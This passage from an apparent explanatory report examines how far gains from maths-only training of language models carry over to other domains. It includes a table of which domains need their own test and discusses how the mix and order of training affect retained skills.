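Most of these experiments use open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. The 32-billion-parameter model in the six-domain study showed almost the same pattern of transfer as the smaller one. Ren and colleagues found that a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model also improved on other tests late in maths-only SFT. Hu and colleagues, however, found that larger models gained more in the domains they had trained on without a matching gain in other domains.

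*ROSS* (2026) tests a newer and somewhat larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Additional maths training raised its scores on every coding and instruction-following test in the comparison. Additional code training barely changed its results on three maths competitions (−1.8, +1.6 and +2.7 points). The model had already been trained extensively, so this is evidence about further training of a capable model.

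None of these studies trains a leading commercial model on a single domain. Developers probably train such models on many more kinds of reasoning, which would leave fewer domains uncovered. Buyers can't easily tell which domains are missing, because developers rarely publish their training data.

### Which domains need their own test

| Domain | After training on maths alone | Can a maths gain stand in for a test? |
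|---|---|---|
| Code | Often better with reinforcement learning; mixed with SFT | Only as a first guess, for easier tasks and a similar model |
| Science | Better in Qwen, slightly worse in Gemma | Only as a first guess, for a similar model |
| Logic puzzles, simulation, tables | Little change | No |
| Law, medicine, finance | Little change or worse | No |
| Planning and tool use | Better in some models and worse in others | No |
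| Following instructions, safety | Sometimes much worse | No |

A reader can guess only the direction of change, even from the first two rows, because a model's code score might rise by one point or by 18. The kind of training also matters, and a buyer often doesn't know whether a maths gain came from SFT or reinforcement learning.

The six-domain study suggests that a small amount of training data from each domain can remedy skill gaps. A model trained on a mixture with 3,000 examples from each domain did about as well in every domain as a model trained on that domain alone, and sometimes better. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found something similar for agents that use software tools. Training on maths, code, science or instruction following alone didn't improve the agents, but the same data helped once the mixture also included examples of tool use.

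However, a model can lose a skill that its training data covered, depending on the order of training. When Yang and colleagues trained their model on science and then on maths, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%, about what guessing would give. When they reversed the order, the science score reached 40.8%. A list of the domains in the training data would not show this difference, so developers need to test earlier skills again after each new stage.

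Even a small test of this kind can catch the worst failures. A hundred zebra puzzles would easily reveal the 45-point gap between Open-Reasoner-Zero and GURU-32B.
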